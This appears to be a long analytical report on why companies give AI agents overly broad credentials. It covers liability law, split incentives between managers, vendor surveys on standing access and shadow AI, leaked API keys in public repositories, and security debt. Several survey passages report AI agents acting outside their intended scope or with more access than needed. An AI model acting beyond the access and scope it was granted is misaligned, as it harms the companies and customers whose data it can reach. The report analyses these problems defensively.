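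Insurance can weaken or strengthen a deployer's incentive to pay for controls. If the retailer insured $300,000 of its $400,000 loss, it would bear only $100,000 and would spend nothing on controls unless the insurer required them or charged less to firms that had them. An exclusion for losses caused by AI would restore the retailer's reason to spend $10,000 on controls, but the retailer would then have to pay the whole $400,000 after a breach, and none of the loss would move to the framework's maker.

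Insurers have a reason to want such exclusions. Anderson and Moore explain that insurers avoid risks that can affect many customers at once, such as an attack on software that thousands of firms use. A weakness in a popular agent framework would be a risk of this kind.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which member states must write into national law by December 9, 2026, puts some losses directly on manufacturers. It treats software as a product and counts a company as the manufacturer if it develops an agent or sells one under its own brand. According to ActuIA, the manufacturer is liable without proof of fault when a defect injures people, causes psychological harm or destroys data they do not use for work, and contracts cannot remove that liability.

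The directive does not cover financial losses. If the retailer's agent leaked bank details and a thief emptied a customer's account, the customer could not use the directive to recover the money. A European company in PocketOS's position could not use it to claim for a deleted business database either. The directive also exempts open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, so it does not apply to unpaid maintainers.

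The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive. Jahangir discussed the gaps this left with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (2026). Lawmakers disagree about whether to bring such rules back, as Stanciuc reported in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (2026).

Liability law also cannot make a firm pay more than it owns. With the numbers above, a firm worth $100,000 would spend nothing on protection even if the law held it responsible for the whole $1.6 million.

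California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack. Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that he wants the court to order safer practices and make the company give up any profits from the risky ones. This would put some of the cost back on the company that ran the agents.

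## Shipping pressure and unclear ownership inside organizations

Even a retailer that bore the whole cost of a data theft might give its agent the master key, because no one person there weighs that cost against the agent's benefits. The support manager's bonus depends on how fast customers get replies, so she wants the agent to start answering them. The security manager has to explain any theft to the board. Economists call it a split incentive when the person who pays for a protection is not the one who gains from it, as when a landlord would have to pay for insulation that lowers only the tenants' heating bills.

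### Two managers and one key

Suppose the customer-service agent is ready to launch with the master key and will save the retailer $2,500 a week in staff time. A credential limited to order records would take two weeks to review and set up and would cost the support department $1,600. Suppose also that the agent's credential has a 2 percent chance of leaking in any year, and that a leak of the master key would cost the retailer $350,000 more than a leak of the narrow one. Keeping the master key then adds $7,000 a year in expected losses, or about $135 a week. All these numbers are invented, and the table covers the agent's first year.

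| Choice | Cost the support manager counts | Cost the security manager counts | Cost to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait two weeks, then launch with the narrow credential | $6,600 | $0 | $6,600 |
| Launch now and replace the master key after two weeks | $1,600 | $270 | $1,870 |
| Launch now and keep the master key | $0 | $7,000 | $7,000 |

The support manager counts the delay and the setup work because both affect her department's results. The security manager counts the expected loss because he will be held responsible for a theft. The company pays for all three, so its cheapest choice is to launch now and replace the key after two weeks. Both managers may want a secure agent, but if the support manager decided alone, she would keep the master key, the most expensive choice for the company. The security manager would delay the launch even if the agent saved $100,000 a week.

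In practice they have to agree, and the natural compromise is an exception. The agent launches with the master key, and the support manager promises to replace it. Once the agent is running, replacing the key costs her $1,600 and gains her nothing. The security manager can enforce the promise only by threatening to switch off a service that customers use. In *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026), Raghu Nandakumara of Illumio, which sells software that limits connections between computer systems, says that organizations mean to tighten an agent's access once they understand it better, "but that day rarely comes".

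The support department also sees the $2,500 in its figures every week, but no one records a theft that a narrow credential prevented. *DASP* (2022), a study of how developers adopt security practices, found that they notice the drawbacks of these practices sooner than the benefits. Developers also tended to leave security to a specialist if their team had one, so hiring a specialist may widen the split.

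### Exceptions, standing access and borrowed accounts

Most of the evidence on how companies resolve this conflict comes from surveys that security vendors paid for. For Delinea's *2026 Identity Security Report*, the polling firm Censuswide surveyed 2,001 IT decision-makers in seven countries who were using or piloting AI. Delinea sells products that control who and what can access company systems. Ninety percent reported pressure on security teams to loosen access controls for AI, but only about 20 percent called it strong.

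Delinea also asked what happens when security requirements conflict with speed. Fewer than a third of respondents said their organization enforces the requirements consistently. A quarter said it grants exceptions case by case, another quarter said it turns controls off temporarily or grants standing access, and 11 percent said people get around the controls with unapproved tools. SecurityBrief's *Firms relax identity controls to speed risky AI rollouts* (2026) reports that two in three organizations do not consistently enforce controls. That figure includes organizations that grant exceptions case by case, and an exception with an end date may be the best choice, as it is for the retailer. About 36 percent of respondents said controls were switched off, replaced with standing access or evaded.

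Standing access stays on whether or not the agent has a task that needs it. With just-in-time access, a system grants a right when a task requires it and withdraws it afterwards. *New Study*, released by the identity company CyberArk in January 2026, reports a November 2025 Censuswide survey of 500 US practitioners. Only 1 percent had fully adopted just-in-time access for privileged accounts, which have powerful rights, and 91 percent said that at least half of their privileged access was always on. The 1 percent figure does not measure how many agents have temporary access, because it counts only full adoption and the question also covered employees and ordinary programs. In Delinea's survey, 17 percent named just-in-time authorization as the usual way to grant access to agents and other programs, while 35 percent named long-lived credentials.

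Companies keep standing access partly because it is reliable. An agent that must request access at three in the morning may stop if nobody is awake to approve it. Seventy-four percent of Delinea's respondents said that standing access was necessary to meet expectations for uptime, and 73 percent agreed that it increases risk. Asked for the biggest barrier to reducing standing access, 25 percent named performance or reliability and 18 percent named business expectations for speed. The rest mostly chose a lack of alternatives, limited tools or older systems, so shipping pressure is one of several causes and not the most commonly named.

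Borrowing an account also saves time at launch. To give the agent its own identity, somebody must file a request, name an owner and list the permissions, whereas the support manager's account already has all the access the agent needs. In the survey mentioned earlier, many organizations ran agents under shared accounts or employees' identities. The Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit, surveyed 228 IT and security professionals in January 2026, and the vendor Aembit paid for the survey and helped write the questions, according to the alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026). Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* adds that 36 percent gave agents dedicated identities and that organizations often use several methods at once.

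In the same survey, 74 percent of respondents said that agents often receive more access than necessary, though this reflects their opinion of agents in general, not a count of their own agents with excess access. Fifty-two percent said that agents at least sometimes inherit access meant for people or other systems. Forty-three percent estimated that setting up credentials for a typical agent takes one to ten days of engineering work, which makes the retailer's $1,600 look low.

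### Who owns an agent's access

The Cloud Security Alliance also asked which team is responsible for agents' identity and access. Among respondents, 28 percent named security teams, 21 percent developers, 19 percent IT, and only 9 percent the identity specialists. The Alliance concluded that no single team owns the problem, but the responses come from different companies, and each company could have a clear owner even if the department varies between them. Better evidence of confusion is that 15 percent did not know who was responsible when an agent did something unintended.

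*More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026) reports another Cloud Security Alliance survey, of 445 IT and security professionals in late 2025. Zenity, which sells security software for agents, paid for the survey. Only 15 percent of respondents said that more than three-quarters of their agents had a defined owner.

Shortcuts at launch make an owner harder to find later. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes three ways in which a company can identify the agent at fault but not the person accountable for it:

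- The agent used an account that several people share or that belongs to nobody.
- The agent serves many people, and the logs do not record who requested each task.
- The company's identity system does not link agents to the people responsible for them.

If the retailer's agent runs under the support manager's account, her actions are hard to tell from the agent's in the logs. If it uses the shared master key, a thief's queries look like those of any other program that uses the key. The company may then be unable to tell whose shortcut led to the theft, so even a strict policy of punishing careless managers would give her little reason to replace the key. Cloud Security Alliance's *Enterprises Are in a “Time-to-Trust” Phase* (2026) summarizes a survey of 285 professionals for the vendor Strata, in which only 28 percent could reliably trace agents' actions to a person or system in all their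 environments.

Nandakumara argues that the business leader who approved an agent should answer for what it does, while the head of security sets the limits on its access. Financial regulators in Britain and Australia are starting to expect companies to name a person accountable for the results of AI. In the example, making the support manager accountable would lead her to count the $7,000 as her own cost, and replacing the key after two weeks would become her cheapest choice too. The security manager would still not count the cost of delay, so he would still prefer to wait. He may also worry about his own liability. *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that heads of security worried about theirs in a survey of 600 for the vendor Trellix.

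### Agents that nobody approved

An employee who wants an agent can avoid the argument between departments by installing one without asking. Security specialists call this shadow AI, though the term mostly covers ordinary tools such as chatbots rather than agents. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) cites a 2025 study of 48,000 people worldwide in which 44 percent admitted using AI in ways that broke their employer's policies, and 61 percent avoided revealing when they had used it.

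The figures for agents come from vendors. In Delinea's survey, 53 percent regularly encountered unapproved AI tools or agents that accessed company systems or data. Delinea also cites the security company Trend Micro, which found that employees at one in five organizations had deployed OpenClaw without IT approval. In Zenity's survey, 54 percent reported between 1 and 100 unapproved agents. Cloud Security Alliance's *82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments* (2026) gives a higher figure, but another department may have properly approved an agent that the security team doesn't know about.

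Employees have several reasons not to ask for approval. They keep the benefit, which may be an hour saved every day or an advantage over colleagues, while the company bears most of the risk. Installation can take one pasted command. Approval takes longer, and 66 percent of CyberArk's respondents said reviews of privileged access delayed projects. Sixty-three percent said employees bypass controls to move faster.

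Some employees may not know they need permission. In *Uneven Self-Reported AI Use* (2026), a study of one software organization, 41 of 65 staff knew of no AI policy and another 18 were unclear about the details. The study did not establish whether the organization had a policy.

A reviewer who approves an agent may be blamed if it leaks data, but probably won't be blamed for an agent that an employee installed in secret. Delay is therefore safer for the reviewer, which makes slow reviews more likely. The longer a review takes, the more employees will install agents on their own. Those agents usually run with the employee's full access, so a slow approval process can leave a company's agents with broader access than a quick one would.

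### Ignorance, accepted risk and split incentives

A manager may leave an agent with full access to the company's systems for any of three reasons, and each calls for a different remedy. She may not know how much the agent can do with that access, in which case telling her should be enough. She may have weighed the risk against the benefit to the whole company and accepted it, in which case nothing needs to change. Or she may know the risk and leave the access in place because another department would bear the loss. In that case, better information will not help, but holding her accountable for the loss might.

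Enterprise Management Associates, a research firm, surveyed 202 technology and security decision-makers at companies with 1,000 or more staff. TechInformed reports that the security vendor Cequence commissioned the survey. According to Cequence, 94 percent were confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 33 percent provisioned agents with least privilege. Many of these companies are probably mistaken about how much access their agents have.

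Delinea's results are harder to explain by ignorance, since 73 percent of its respondents agreed that standing access increases risk and 68 percent said that security teams often accept it under operational pressure. In a study by Economist Enterprise, 90 percent of business leaders acknowledged that they deploy agents faster than their security teams can evaluate or govern them, according to AAP, an Australian news agency. The study, which the security company Rubrik supported, surveyed more than 800 leaders in nine countries who already ran agents.

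*Working conditions and cybersecurity* (Gerdenitsch and Wurhofer, 2023) reports a survey of 214 employees in four public organizations. Employees who knew more about security followed the rules more closely, but the connection was weaker among those under time pressure. The survey relied on employees' own accounts at a single point in time, so it cannot establish that pressure caused the difference. If pressure did weaken the connection, training would help least in the teams with the tightest deadlines.

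Some companies may have accepted the risk deliberately. *Illumio warns AI authority is outpacing security controls* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports on a survey for Illumio of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers in ten markets, 56 percent of whom were willing to accept more cyber risk than a year earlier. Seventy percent now let AI make decisions and take actions that would have required a person's approval a year before. Removing those approvals could be sensible, since models improved over the year and an approval that people give without reading adds little protection.

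However, a company needs some estimate of a risk to accept it reasonably. Only 49 percent of Illumio's respondents could see and audit every action an agent takes, and 62 percent agreed that they had deployed AI tools before setting up the right safeguards. Gerald Auger, a security specialist whom Delinea quotes, thinks companies are accepting AI risk without understanding it "qualitatively or quantitatively".

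### How far to trust the surveys

The survey sponsors sell the controls that their respondents lack, so they gain from alarming results. The respondents are decision-makers answering for whole organizations, including teams whose work they may never see. Even honest answers depend heavily on the wording, and the surveys' figures don't all measure the same thing. In Zenity's survey, 47 percent had suffered a security incident involving an agent in the past year. EMA asked whether an agent had ever acted outside its intended scope, and 65 percent said yes. Illumio counted any AI-related security issue or warning sign and got 76 percent, while the study for Rubrik found that 98 percent had experienced a disruptive incident involving agents.

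"Pressure" is just as loose a word. It covers both a manager who asks once whether a review could finish by Friday and a chief executive who threatens to overrule the security team. Some of the pressure may also be justified. A rule that makes a person confirm every login works badly for a program that runs all night, and someone can ask for a different rule without asking for less security.

Academic studies of deadlines and software support the vendors' account of the direction of the effect but give less reason to think it dominates. *Time Pressure in Software Engineering* (2019), a systematic review, found that most high-quality studies reported higher productivity and lower quality under time pressure, and that the effect appeared most often in quality assurance. *Rushed to crack* (Chowdhury, Adam and Teubner, 2023) describes how people under time pressure make quick, emotional decisions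 and justify insecure workarounds. Both papers concern work in general, not access for agents.

Mattukat, Langstrof and Lichter (2025), in *Challenges in Developing Secure Software*, interviewed 19 people at 12 German companies and counted how often they raised each difficulty. The complexity of security had 12 mentions, constant change had 8, high costs had 7, conflicting priorities had 5, and the separation of responsibilities between departments had 3. One manager said that customers never refuse security outright but often give features higher priority. The sample is too small to rank causes reliably, but the results suggest that even if a company removed the deadline and aligned the two managers' incentives, the engineer might still struggle to work out which tables the agent needs.

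None of these studies compared the access of agents that teams launched under a tight deadline with that of similar agents launched without one. Company records of credentials and launch dates would allow this comparison without relying on anyone's definition of pressure.

### When moving early is worth the risk

A company can have good reasons to launch quickly. In the example, waiting two weeks for the narrow credential would give up $5,000 in savings to avoid $270 in expected losses. If the company could never replace the master key, launching with it would still be better than waiting whenever the agent saved more than $2,700 a week. If a competitor were about to launch a similar service, a delay could cost far more than the lost savings.

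This argument supports launching with the master key, but not keeping it. Replacing the key after two weeks costs the company $1,870 no matter how valuable the agent is. The calculation also assumes that the retailer could survive the loss. A small firm that would go bankrupt after a $350,000 theft has reason to wait, even if launching sooner is better on average.

The benefit of moving early is also uncertain. *How to Compare the Security of Code Written by Humans* (2026) cites a randomized trial in which experienced open-source developers took 19 percent longer to finish tasks when they used AI tools. The trial dates from 2025, and agents have improved so much since then that it is poor evidence of their current speed. It still shows why a company should measure the savings instead of assuming them. The support manager in the example has as much reason to overstate the $2,500 as the security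 manager has to overstate the risk.

Companies that have had trouble with agents seem to think they are worth keeping. In EMA's survey, 29 percent said that an agent's out-of-scope action had measurably affected the organization, yet according to SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise*, only 2.5 percent had paused deployment over risk or governance concerns. The benefits may well have outweighed the damage, but the numbers would look the same if the managers who decided to continue did not have to deal with the damage themselves.

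## Leaked secrets in public repositories

Surveys record what managers say about their agents' credentials, but researchers can search public code for the credentials themselves. Some of the millions of public projects on GitHub contain working keys, including keys that agents use.

### How a key reaches a public repository

Git is a program that keeps the history of a project folder, called a repository. Each time a developer saves a set of changes, Git records it as a commit. Anyone can read the commits she uploads to a public repository.

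Suppose the retailer's engineer wants her coding agent to look up orders while she tests the order server. She has picked a static key because OAuth would take days to set up. To connect the agent, she creates a file called `.mcp.json` in the project folder:

```json
{
  "mcpServers": {
    "orders": {
      "type": "http",
      "url": "https://orders.example.com/mcp",
      "headers": {
        "Authorization": "Bearer ord_7Qm2xV9tRk4LpZ8w"
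      }
    }
  }
}
```

The key is the string after "Bearer". Her colleagues need the same connection, and Anthropic's *Connect Claude Code to tools via MCP*, part of the Claude Code manual, advises teams to commit this file so that everyone gets the same tools. If the repository is public, or the company makes it public later, anyone can read the key.

The same file can take the key from outside:

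```json
{
  "mcpServers": {
    "orders": {
      "type": "http",
      "url": "https://orders.example.com/mcp",
      "headers": {
        "Authorization": "Bearer ${ORDERS_KEY}"
      }
    }
  }
}
```

When Claude Code loads this version, it replaces `${ORDERS_KEY}` with the value of an environment variable on the user's machine, so a stranger who reads the file learns only the variable's name. But each colleague has to get the key separately and set the variable before the agent can connect, whereas the first file works for everyone who downloads it.

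By default, Claude Code saves a new server's settings in a private file in the user's home folder rather than in the shared file. However, several examples in its manual put a key directly in the setup command. If a user copies one of them and adds the option for sharing the server, the key ends up in the file that the team will commit. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), an annual report by a company that sells tools for finding leaked secrets, describes the same habit in the setup guides of popular MCP servers. Some guides pass a key in the command that starts the server, and some put a database address that includes the username and password in the configuration file.

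Deleting a key from a repository doesn't remove it from earlier commits. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026), a study of software packages that language models invent, describes a similar leak of a confidential list. The researchers committed the list to a public repository on April 30, 2026, and noticed on July 23. They removed it from the current version in August and from the history in November. By then people had downloaded an archived copy 20 times, and a stranger's public copy of the repository still contains the list. A leaked key is easier to deal with, because the service that issued the key can cancel it.

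### How researchers count leaked keys

Many services give their keys a recognizable form. Amazon's access key IDs, for example, start with AKIA, followed by 16 capital letters or digits. A program that searches for this pattern rarely matches ordinary text by accident, but it also matches sample keys such as AKIAXXXEXAMPLEKEYXXX. Pattern matching misses most passwords, which have no fixed form, and a new service's keys until someone writes a pattern for them.

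Looser search patterns match more real secrets, but also more strings that aren't secrets. In *WildCode Revisited* (2025), researchers searched programmers' conversations with a chatbot for strings that looked like keys and used a trained model to remove the placeholders. They then read the remaining 209 conversations and found real secrets in 111.

Another method measures how random a string looks. Its entropy is

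H = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

where p(x) is the share of the string's characters that are x. The string "aaaaaaaa" scores 0 and eight different characters score 3. Long random keys score high, but so do the random-looking identifiers that programs use for files and records. The formula also ignores the order of the characters, so "0123456789abcdef" scores 4, the highest possible for 16 characters, although no service would issue it as a key. Detection tools therefore often add checks for sequences and dictionary words.

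The most direct way to check a leaked key is to send it to its service and see whether the service accepts it. This can miss keys that worked when they leaked but no longer do, and it can count keys that open only a test account. GitGuardian rates about 10 percent of working secrets as low-impact. Of the 1.3 million secrets it could not test, it rated 17,000 as critical. Testing also means using somebody else's key, which could run up a bill for the owner.

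Agents leak keys in places that these methods don't usually cover. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) describes keys written in plain-language instructions for an agent, and keys printed in program output that the agent's model then reads.

### The first large count

The first large academic count of leaked secrets predates coding agents. In *How Bad Can It Git?*, Meli, McNiece and Reaves (2019) searched new GitHub files continuously from October 2017 to April 2018. They also searched a snapshot of 13 percent of public repositories. They wrote patterns for 15 kinds of API key and 4 kinds of private key (a secret file that proves a person's or machine's identity), then discarded matches with unusual entropy, English words or obvious sequences.

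"How Bad Can It Git?" reports 201,642 unique secrets in more than 100,000 repositories. About 99 percent of the strings that matched its patterns passed its filters. Pairs of researchers read the files around a sample of 240 candidates and estimated that 89 percent of all the secrets were sensitive. To protect the owners, the researchers did not test any keys.

Almost a quarter of the total were Google OAuth IDs, which are often not secret on their own. But in nearly 90 percent of the newly committed files that contained one, Meli and colleagues found a companion secret within five lines. The count also depends heavily on the detector. TruffleHog, a popular tool for finding secrets, recognized only about a quarter of the secrets they had collected.

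Developers removed about 6 percent of the secrets within an hour of discovery, and 81 percent were still in place after 16 days. None of the developers who removed a secret but kept the repository also erased the secret from the repository's history. Even removal within an hour may be too slow, since a newly uploaded string typically appeared in GitHub's search results after 20 seconds.

### GitGuardian's count for 2025

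In its latest annual scan of public GitHub commits, published in March 2026, GitGuardian counted 28.65 million new secrets in 2025, 34 percent more than in 2024. Keys for AI services rose by 81 percent to 1,275,105.

GitGuardian profits when companies worry about leaks. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) calls GitGuardian's earlier figures "a vendor measurement, not a census", because the total depends on what the detectors cover, how they treat duplicates and whether anyone checks that a key works. For example, GitGuardian first reported 23.77 million secrets for 2024. The total fell to about 21 million after the company improved its filter for false matches and reprocessed its data back to 2021, as SC Media's *AI coding assistants twice as likely to leak secrets* (2026) reports. GitGuardian's willingness to lower its own figure suggests that it wasn't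 only seeking an alarming total.

Part of the 81 percent growth in leaked AI keys may come from relabeling. GitGuardian added 105 detectors in 2025, many of them for AI services, and says that some keys it would once have classed as generic now count toward a particular provider.

GitGuardian also found 24,008 different secrets in MCP configuration files like the engineer's. Of these, 2,117 (8.8 percent) worked when it tested them. The rest include expired keys and keys it could not test, so at least 8.8 percent were dangerous at some point. MCP files held fewer than one in a thousand of the secrets GitGuardian counted that year.

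*Same Name, Different Server* (2026), an independent study of listings and source code for 14,353 MCP servers, found only a small number of credentials that looked live rather than like placeholders. The researchers excluded test and demonstration files and did not check whether the keys worked. They also studied the servers' code, whereas GitGuardian studied the files people write to connect to the servers, which is where setup guides tell users to put the key.

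### Whether AI coding caused the rise

*AI Coding Assistants Drive Surge in Secret Leaks on GitHub* (2026), an entry with an AI-generated summary in the OECD's register of AI incidents, makes a causal claim in its title. The evidence is GitGuardian's finding that 3.2 percent of commits made with Claude Code leaked a secret, compared with 1.5 percent of all public commits.

GitGuardian counted a commit as AI-assisted if its author was the known account of an AI tool, or if its message had a "Co-Authored-By" line with the tool's email address. Claude Code commits made up 0.4 percent of everything GitGuardian scanned and 0.9 percent of the leaks, or about 258,000 secrets. The total number of leaked secrets rose by about 7.3 million, so even if none of the secrets in Claude Code commits would have leaked without the tool, they would account for only about 3.5 percent of the rise. Keys for AI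 services account for about 8 percent, regardless of who committed them.

However, many AI-assisted commits carry no such mark. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, searched more than 180 million repositories for traces of coding agents. GitHub Copilot left traces in fewer than 0.5 percent of commits, and Cursor left none, although tens of thousands of projects contained configuration files for each. GitGuardian's 1.5 percent therefore covers many commits that people wrote with AI, and AI's real contribution could be much larger than 3.5 percent.

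GitHub-wide totals avoid this problem because they include every commit, marked or not. The table's 2024 figures for secrets and commits are calculated from GitGuardian's 2025 figures and growth rates.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| New secrets | 21.4 million | 28.65 million | +34% |
| Public commits | 1.36 billion | 1.94 billion | +43% |
| Active developers | 17.1 million | 22.8 million | +33% |
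| Secrets per 1,000 commits | 15.7 | 14.8 | −6% |
| Secrets per active developer | 1.25 | 1.26 | under 1% |

The average commit became slightly less likely to leak a secret, and the average developer leaked as many secrets as before. If AI made commits across GitHub much more likely to leak secrets, something else must have offset the increase, possibly GitHub's own check, which blocks some commits that contain known types of key.

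The 6 percent fall in secrets per commit depends on how commits are counted. *GitHub's 2025 Report Reveals Some Surprising Developer Trends* (It's FOSS) gives GitHub's figure of nearly 1 billion commits, up 25 percent, for a year that ended in August. At that growth rate, secrets per commit would have risen by about 7 percent. *Software Collaboration Hits 5 Billion GitHub Commits* (Xu, Zamora and colleagues, 2026) gives a total several times larger. GitGuardian's commit count best matches its secret count because both come from the same scan, but a 6 percent change is too small to support a strong conclusion.

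AI could also have caused the rise by bringing more people and more code to GitHub. GitHub says that 80 percent of its new developers use Copilot in their first week, though this does not show how many would have joined without it. If AI did bring them, it increased the number of leaks without making any single commit riskier, and safer AI tools would do little to slow that growth. Daring Fireball's *Commits on GitHub Are Up 14× Year-Over-Year* (2026) quotes GitHub's chief operating officer as saying that commits had reached 275 million a week in April 2026, so the number of leaks in 2026 may be far higher than in 2025.

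### The tool, its users or their projects

The gap between 3.2 and 1.5 percent still needs an explanation, and the 3.2 percent itself is doubtful. GitGuardian's monthly figures for Claude Code peaked at 31 secrets per 1,000 commits in August 2025 and fell to 13 in December, matching the rate for commits by people. The yearly average can't be 32 per 1,000 if no month was above 31. More than a quarter of the year's Claude Code commits came in December, so the monthly figures allow a yearly rate of about 26 per 1,000 at most. Either GitGuardian measured the monthly and yearly rates differently, or one of them is wrong.

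Commit size may explain some of the gap. From April, the average Claude Code commit contained about twice as many lines as a commit by a person, so with about twice the secrets, the rate per line would be about the same. However, *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026) found that commits involving AI were smaller than comparable human ones, so size may explain the gap in GitGuardian's sample even if AI commits are not generally larger.

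The users may differ too, since people who had never programmed before could publish software with Claude Code and might not know that exposing a key is dangerous. The older evidence gives this idea little support, but it dates from 2018, when almost everyone who committed code could write it. Meli and colleagues compared about 180,000 contributors to leaking repositories with 360,000 others and found only small differences in how active they were on GitHub. They also traced a leaked key for a European government agency's website to a developer with nearly ten years' experience.

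The kind of project also affects how many keys a developer has to handle. An application that calls a language model, a search service and a hosted database needs three keys, while a library that sorts lists needs none. Leaked keys for Supabase, a hosted database popular with people who build applications with AI, rose by 992 percent in 2025. Khosravani and Mockus found that projects tend to adopt agents either at the start or after years of development. The start is also when a developer connects the services and first has to store the keys.

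The tool could be responsible if, for instance, it copied a key from the conversation into a file or committed a configuration file that the user had forgotten about. The fall after August supports this, because it coincided with the release of a new model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, in late September. But Claude Code commits grew from 22 in January to 2.16 million in December, so the December figure probably comes mostly from different people than the August one. GitGuardian warns against reading the gap as a simple failure of the tool, since a developer decides what to commit.

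Independent work has not settled whether AI agents hard-code credentials more often than people do. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) ran an automated scanner on 675 security-related changes that AI agents had proposed to software projects. Hard-coded credentials made up 48 of the weaknesses it found, or 5.7 percent. This confirms that agents write credentials into code, but the scan did not cover comparable changes by people. A better test would count secrets per line in the same developers' commits to the same projects, with and without an agent.

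### Leaks as evidence about defaults

The MCP files are the clearest link between leaks and defaults. A user who follows certain setup guides exactly will put a key in a file, and thousands of such files are public. In most of these cases the guide's author chose to put the key there, so changing a setting in the software would not help readers of the old guide. The count does not show how common the mistake is, because GitGuardian doesn't say how many of the MCP files it scanned contained no secret.

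Leaks also show where people store keys but not what the keys give access to. If the engineer moves the master key into an environment variable, she no longer appears in the statistics, but her agent can still read the payroll tables, and someone who gets into her machine can steal the key. In an attack in November 2025, malicious software packages collected environment files and other secrets from thousands of computers. GitGuardian analyzed the stolen data from 6,943 of them and found 33,185 different secrets, at least 3,760 of which still worked. Leak statistics also omit servers with no login and agents with no sandbox, because these defaults don't leak a key.

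Private code probably contains more secrets than public code. In 2025, GitGuardian found at least one secret in 32.2 percent of the internal repositories it monitored, compared with 5.6 percent of public ones. The two groups may differ in other ways, since companies that pay for scanning are probably not typical. GitGuardian also found that 28 percent of the incidents it recorded inside organizations began entirely outside code, in places such as Slack messages and support tickets.

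Counts of leaked keys are also a poor measure of harm, because usually only the service or the victim can tell whether anyone has misused a working key found on GitHub. Meli and colleagues found one user whose repositories contained 564 Google keys, apparently to get around limits on copying videos from YouTube. They suspected but could not confirm that he had obtained the keys by fraud. Some of the worst thefts don't involve public code. GitGuardian reports that in October 2025 a criminal group copied 28,000 private repositories from the consulting business of the software company Red Hat. The repositories included some customers' credentials, which the group claimed to have used to enter those customers' systems.

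## How a temporary shortcut becomes security debt

A leaked key is dangerous only while it works, and many leaked keys work for years. The master key that the retailer's support manager promised to replace after two weeks could easily keep working that long. Security specialists use the term security debt for a weakness like this, which people know about but put off fixing, leaving the company exposed.

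### What counts as security debt

The term "security debt" grew out of "technical debt". *Strategic Technical Debt* (Azarang and Azarang Esfandiari, 2026) recounts that in 1992 the programmer Ward Cunningham compared imperfect code to a loan, to explain to people outside engineering why a team might sensibly ship it first and repair it later. *A Practical Guide to Establishing Technical Debt Management (TDM Guide for Practitioners)* (2026) defines technical debt as design or code that helps in the short term but makes later changes costly or impossible. By this definition, technical debt causes trouble only if someone wants to change the system, whereas security debt can do harm even if nobody touches it. If the retailer never changes its order server again, the untidy code causes no trouble, but a thief can still steal the key.

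Boufaied, Ghaleb and Masood (2025) interviewed 22 software practitioners in ten countries for *Security Debt in Practice*. They treat security debt as a kind of technical debt and include weaknesses that developers created by accident, for lack of training. This makes debt hard to tell from an unknown flaw. For example, an engineer might give an agent a "read-only" role without realizing that it also covers payroll. Nobody has postponed a repair at that point, so the comparison with a loan doesn't fit. It fits once a colleague notices the problem and schedules the repair for next quarter.

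An accepted risk also involves a known weakness, but somebody with the authority to decide has weighed the cost of fixing it against the likely loss and chosen to leave it. When the security manager grants a two-week exception for the master key, he accepts the risk for two weeks. If the key is still in use in the third week and nobody has made a new decision, the shortcut has become debt. Developers often record such shortcuts in "TODO" comments, and *What Can Self-Admitted Technical Debt Tell Us About Security?* (2024) surveyed 222 open-source developers about the security risks in debt they admit to. A comment shows that somebody knew about the weakness, but it doesn't set a date for the repair.

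Researchers have not agreed on a definition of security debt. *Vulnerability Patching Across Software Products and Software Components* (Ruohonen, Abdullahi and Tiwari, 2025) calls it "not a well-defined concept" and cites a definition by Kruke and colleagues, who interviewed 26 practitioners at a large software company. They counted any design or implementation that hinders, or could hinder, a system's security goal. In *Security Debt in Practice*, a lecture with the same title as the interview study, Kruke quoted a practitioner who held one hand high for the secure system and the other below it for the real one, and called the gap the debt. By that standard, a newly found flaw is already debt. Veracode, which sells tools that scan software for flaws, counts a known flaw as debt only after it has gone unfixed for a year. That cutoff is arbitrary, but it lets researchers count security debt.

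*Managing Security in Software* argues that developers and managers can see and discuss security risk more easily when specialists express it as technical debt.

### Principal and interest

*Identification and Measurement of Technical Debt Requirements in Software Development* (2021), a literature review, distinguishes the principal (the cost of finishing the postponed work) from the interest (the extra cost of leaving it unfinished). For the retailer's master key, the principal is the $1,600 it costs to set up a narrow credential. The interest is the $7,000 a year in expected losses that the master key adds.

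The principal can also grow. Azarang and Azarang Esfandiari call a shortcut contagious when other programs come to depend on it. Suppose colleagues build a returns tool and a staff rota that send their requests through the agent's order server because its master key can reach every table they need. Narrowing the key would now break both tools. If sorting out each program's access costs another $1,600, the principal rises by that amount with each program, while the expected loss stays the same because the key is still in one place.

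| Programs that rely on the master key | Cost of the fix | Time for the fix to pay for itself |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,600 | Under 3 months |
| 6 | $9,600 | About 16 months |
| 12 | $19,200 | About 33 months |

If the retailer plans to replace the order server in a year, the break-even rule favors the fix when one program relies on the key, but not when six do. A repair that was clearly worthwhile at launch can therefore stop being worthwhile through delay alone, even though the key is as dangerous as before. Azarang and Azarang Esfandiari acknowledge that their mathematical model leaves out this growth in the number of programs, and their working paper contains no measurements. But such growth would explain why a sensible manager who inherits the key might leave it alone.

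### Where the comparison with a loan fails

Azarang and Azarang Esfandiari describe technical debt as a company borrowing from its own future. That is right for untidy code, but with the master key, the retailer's customers carry part of the risk without having agreed to it.

A borrower also knows the interest rate and pays it regularly, while the retailer can only guess at its 2 percent yearly chance of a leak and pays nothing until one happens. At that rate, a manager who never replaces the key has an 82 percent chance of seeing no leak in ten years, and will then probably conclude that keeping the key cost nothing.

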